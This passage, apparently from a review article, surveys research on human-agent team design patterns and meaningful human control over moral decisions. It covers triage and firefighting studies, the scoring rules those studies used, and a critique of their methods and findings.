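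Everyone in the second test used the task-exchange pattern. The test compared explanations with no explanations, so it cannot show whether the pattern itself helps a team that includes a person. The evidence that the pattern improves performance comes only from simulated teams of agents with perfect knowledge.

Researchers can sometimes test a pattern with people before building a capable agent. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, including Neerincx, used a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person plays the part of the agent, to evaluate patterns for learning together in a search-and-rescue task. This makes early tests cheaper, but a human stand-in may understand a colleague's hesitation in a way that the eventual software cannot.

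### A library still in pieces

Even good experiments are hard to combine if each research team uses a different task. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues observed in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that researchers had used most test environments, which included flat grids and virtual reality, only once or twice. One group had used a shooting game to study how agents repair broken trust, and another had used a search-and-rescue task to study trust, so nobody could easily tell whether a difference in results came from the agents or the setting.

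Verhagen and colleagues called for adjustable test environments, common templates for describing studies and a library of all team design patterns. They suggested dividing the library into abstract and concrete patterns so that researchers could derive general patterns from specific ones. TU Delft already had a wiki page that collected patterns and papers, but their call shows that the field still lacked a shared library more than six years after van Diggelen and colleagues proposed one for designers and working agents.

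The patterns remain in use. In 2026, van Tuijn and colleagues described them as templates that capture best practices for joint operations, and applied them to the uncrewed naval vessel. "Best practices" overstates the evidence, because the patterns' effect on performance is mostly untested. Catalogues of patterns for agents built on language models also appeared in 2026, but the shared term doesn't show that team design patterns influenced them, since software engineers had been collecting design patterns for three decades.

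## Dividing moral decisions between people and agents

A moral decision is one that affects people's safety, privacy or other values. Firefighters divide such a decision between themselves and software when they choose whether the software may alert the public on its own. Someone has to answer for the decision if it goes wrong, and an agent has no legal standing to do so. Researchers therefore look for ways to keep agents under "meaningful human control", which requires that people can make informed, timely choices about what an agent does and bear responsibility for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be accountable if a machine committed a war crime.

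Most researchers in this field do not think a person has to approve every action. But when a person receives control as suddenly as the driver of the autonomous car does, that control is only nominal.

### Moral tasks and moral capacity

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, extended the notation to cover these decisions. Their co-authors were Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Neerincx and Catholijn Jonker. They coloured ordinary work blue and moral work red, and treated making a moral decision as direct work. They also named three kinds of indirect moral work:

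- Moral supervision is watching for situations that call for a moral decision.
- Value elicitation is making people's values explicit and transferring them to an agent.
- Explaining the moral context is telling a teammate what is at stake.

The researchers assumed that people can do all of the moral work. An ordinary artificial agent can do none of it, a partial artificial moral agent can help a person with it, and a full moral agent can make moral decisions alone. Later drawings show an actor's moral capacity as a heart, a half heart or no heart.

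The 2020 paper combined these elements in four patterns.

| Pattern | What the person does | What the agent must know about values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Watches the work and takes over moral decisions | Nothing | An overloaded or bored person may miss a moral decision |
| Supported moral decision-making | Watches only for moral issues, then decides with the agent's explanation | Enough to explain what is at stake | The explanation may bias the person |
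| Coactive moral decision-making | Stands by until the agent calls, then decides with its help | Enough to recognise a moral issue and support the decision | The handover may take too long, and the person cannot step in earlier |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | States values beforehand | Enough to decide alone | People's values may be impossible to capture adequately |

In one of the paper's two scenarios, surveillance drones search an area, profile people who look suspicious and warn them. Profiling someone invades their privacy, but failing to do so may put others at risk. When a human is the moral decision maker, the operator has to notice that a drone is about to profile someone. If the operator misses it, the drone carries on and in effect makes the moral decision itself. The operator is still responsible, and the researchers warned that a badly applied pattern could make the operator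 a scapegoat, a danger that grows with the number of drones to monitor.

In the other scenario, a robot is operating on a patient when a complication arises. The surgeon interrupts to treat it, but the treatment would reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that conflicts with a decision the patient made earlier. Under supported moral decision-making, the robot reminds the surgeon of that decision and explains how each option would affect the patient. The surgeon still decides, and is less likely to act on instinct alone.

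From the top of the table to the bottom, the person does less and the agent needs more knowledge of values. The researchers doubted that anyone could build a full artificial moral agent soon, if ever. They offered all four patterns as illustrations and did not test them. They also stressed that a pattern assigns responsibilities to people and agents within a team but does not define legal responsibility. This leaves open the legal objection that an expert later raised with van Stijn.

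### Taking over or deciding beforehand

In 2023, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues applied these ideas to military teams. The example of a drone that inspects an area from low altitude shows how two of their patterns differ.

In the takeover pattern, the drone flies by itself while a person watches for moral issues. If civilians appear, the person takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough inspection or send it higher to protect the civilians' privacy. In the prior control pattern, the drone follows a rule, set by the person before the mission, that it may not fly low over civilians.

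A person who takes over from the agent can use current information but may have little time to think. Deciding beforehand gives them more time, but they have to foresee what will happen. For example, an operator who bans low flights over civilians may not have considered that the drone could help an injured civilian by flying closer. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommended making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments, and one of their patterns combines the two.

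Prior control also makes it harder to say who has decided. The researchers defined meaningful human control as people making all moral decisions, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo fits this definition easily, because people choose the target before launch. The definition is harder to apply to a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound, or to an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers accepted that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

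They also asked eight soldiers to try a virtual mission with a dog-shaped robot after an explosion in a block of flats. Some soldiers said that control mattered but should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they could not see what the robot was doing. The researchers suggested more prior control to limit the workload, but the exercise did not test this because they had not yet chosen team design patterns for it.

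### Three ways to share triage

An earlier experiment had let people try both forms of control. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), which Neerincx did not co-author, simulated triage in a hospital during a pandemic. A health professional and an agent had to send each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home, and there were too few beds. Patients got worse while they waited, so a slow decision could also harm them.

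The study compared three patterns.

| Pattern | Who decides | What the agent must know about values | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The professional makes every decision, with advice from the agent | No explicit model of values, since it learns from people's past decisions | Poor advice may sway the professional, who has no time to read the explanation |
| Dynamic task allocation | The agent passes moral decisions to the professional and makes the rest; the professional can change this division | Enough to recognise a moral decision | The agent keeps a moral decision and the professional does not notice in time |
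| Supervised autonomy | The agent makes every decision; the professional watches and can adjust its values for next time | Enough to make moral decisions | The agent applies a poor model of values faster than anyone can follow |

Van der Waa and colleagues also proposed three measures of meaningful human control:

- Experienced control: whether the people in the team feel in control.
- Compliance with ethical guidelines: whether the team's behaviour follows the relevant laws, codes or rules.
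- Compliance with moral values: whether people find the team's behaviour ethically appropriate.

On this view, a team can be under meaningful human control even if the agent makes every decision during the work, as long as the agent follows people's guidelines and values and those people feel in control. The 2023 paper uses a stricter definition. It also replaces the measure for guidelines with one for moral ability, which is whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation.

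### How the agents scored patients

The agents were simple rule-based programs. The decision-support agent relied on answers from ten people without medical expertise, who had said where they would send each patient if beds were unlimited. It recommended their most common choice, or the next most common if no bed was free.

The agents for the other two patterns gave each patient a score. Severe symptoms counted as 3, average as 2 and mild as 1. The professional then answered four questions about whether to give priority to patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. Each preference added 0.25 to the score of a patient who matched it and subtracted 0.25 from the score of one who did not. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

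Suppose a professional gives priority to women, people under 60, medical workers and parents. The example below applies this rule to two invented patients (author's calculation).

| | Nurse of 45 with children | Retired male teacher of 70 without children |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Average: 2 | Severe: 3 |
| Four preferences | +1 | −1 |
| Final score | 3 | 2 |
| Decision | Intensive care | Ward |

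Three preferences would be enough for the demographic details to outweigh the severity of the illness, with scores of 2.75 and 2.25. The questionnaire asked which patients should have priority but not how much priority to give them, so a professional who wanted parenthood to count only in a tie could get an agent that sent a sicker patient to the ward.

The rule also led the agent to recognise only a narrow set of decisions as moral. Under dynamic task allocation, it passed the decision to the professional if two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. A single difference in preferences would break the tie, although choosing between two very ill patients because one has children is plainly a moral decision. Under supervised autonomy, the agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first.

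### What the health professionals reported

Seven health professionals took part in November 2020, in sessions of about two hours. They sorted 16 patients alone and then 16 more with each pattern, always in the order decision support, dynamic task allocation, supervised autonomy. One person missed dynamic task allocation because of a technical problem. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them about their experience.

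Five of the seven professionals ranked decision support first, mainly because it let them make every decision themselves. They generally felt in control, but many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion. They thought the advice reflected what doctors usually do, but it came from the ten people without medical expertise. One professional said that "all those other doctors probably know best".

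With dynamic task allocation, the professionals liked being able to overrule the agent's division of patients and found the work faster. But the agent could fill the last intensive care bed while they were busy with another patient, so many felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own.

Six of the seven participants ranked supervised autonomy last because they could not overrule the agent. The seventh favoured it, but only if people could overrule the agent. Some recognised their own stated values in the agent's choices, but none felt that setting those values beforehand gave them control. They also felt less responsible for the patients than under the other patterns.

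Participants mostly didn't read the explanations, although all seven said afterwards that explanations were useful. One said of supervised autonomy, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Unread explanations are a problem for all three patterns, because the explanations were supposed to help people notice when the agent was wrong.

The paper is inconsistent about what the participants preferred. One passage reports that three preferred decision support and two wanted it combined with dynamic task allocation, while another says all preferred decision support. The ranking by five people fits the first passage if those five include the two who wanted a combination. The paper also describes how seven people coped with the pressure of dynamic task allocation, although only six tried it.

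The fixed order further weakens the comparison, because participants always used supervised autonomy last, when they were more practised but perhaps tired, and just after a round in which they could overrule the agent. The study examined only how much control participants felt they had, and did not measure whether the teams complied with guidelines or with the participants' values.

### The case for prior control

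The triage results seem to count against van Diggelen and colleagues' later recommendation to make moral decisions in advance. People who do not feel responsible for an agent they instructed may not supervise it carefully or correct its values afterwards. By the study's definition, a team in which nobody feels in control lacks one of the three parts of meaningful human control.

But participants tried only a limited form of prior control. They answered four short questions once, could not say how much each preference mattered and did not revise their answers after watching the agent. Revision is the main way people control an agent under supervised autonomy. An officer who sets a clear limit, such as a minimum altitude over civilians, can predict the drone's behavior much better than a nurse can predict how four preferences will affect a score. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that agents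 could simulate the consequences of instructions, which would let the nurse see the problem before any patients arrived.

Prior control might still produce better decisions even if it did not make people feel more in control. To find out, researchers have to measure what the team does as well as how people feel.

### A second triage study

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, again without Neerincx. Their 21 participants, who had no medical background, first sorted patients alone and then tried the same three patterns in random order.

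| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No significant difference between the patterns |
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | Most with dynamic task allocation, followed by decision support; supervised autonomy did not differ significantly from working alone |
| Decisions that matched participants' values | Scores close to zero throughout |
| Simulated patients who survived | More with decision support and dynamic task allocation than with supervised autonomy |

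The values measure failed, and the researchers said this was because their questionnaire had not made participants think deeply about their values. The result for self-rated control does not support what the health professionals said in 2021, but the questions may have been poor. One asked whether care had been well distributed, and a person could agree without having had any control over it. The paper nevertheless describes its subjective measures as sensitive to the differences between patterns. The significant differences were in how likeable, believable and morally demanding participants found the task, none of which measures control.

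The guideline results give better evidence, but a single medical expert judged in advance which decisions were acceptable for each patient, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who kept an intensive care bed for someone sicker could therefore lose points for a sensible decision.

Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that prior control seems to contribute little to meaningful human control. Their evidence counts against the agent they tested, but that agent was another simple program. Under its new scoring rule, a patient with severe symptoms started with exactly the 3 points needed for intensive care, so any overall deduction, such as for low fitness, sent the patient to the ward (author's calculation). A better rule might have followed the guidelines more closely.

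### How much should the agent keep for itself?

Dynamic task allocation did well on the guidelines, but designers still have to choose which decisions the agent should hand to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this with 72 people, mostly under 35, recruited through their university and personal contacts. Each participant worked with two agents in simulated burning buildings, on decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim.

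The agents predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on ratings from 54 other people. One agent handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the person, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5. For a rescue in a very hot building, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the formula is 6.47 minus 0.05 for each minute left before the building may collapse. With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47, so the first agent hands over the decision and the second decides alone. With 20 minutes left, the score is 5.47, so both agents hand it over (author's calculation).

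The less autonomous agent passed about 71% of decisions to people, compared with 19% for the other. Participants trusted it more on moral matters and agreed more often with how it divided the decisions. They also had a slightly higher degree of meaningful human control over it, at 51% compared with 47% on a combined measure. Verhagen and colleagues used the lowest of five measures as this score, including awareness of the situation, sense of responsibility, and whether people stepped in when they should. The more autonomous agent gave people more occasions to fail to step in, so the method partly favoured the less autonomous one.

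The right to overrule the agent was of limited use. According to the researchers, people became uncomfortable with an agent deciding at a level of 4.2. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions at or above this level, participants took back only 27% of them on average. Only about half of the participants noticed that the two agents divided decisions differently.

Explanations helped more here than in the triage studies. Participants who saw the possible consequences of each option took decisions back from the agent more often than those who saw which factors had affected the score or who got no extra information. With the more autonomous agent, they did this more often as moral sensitivity rose above about 4. However, their combined control scores were not significantly higher. Verhagen and colleagues suggested that the extra decisions made the work more demanding, which made it harder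 for people to keep an overview.
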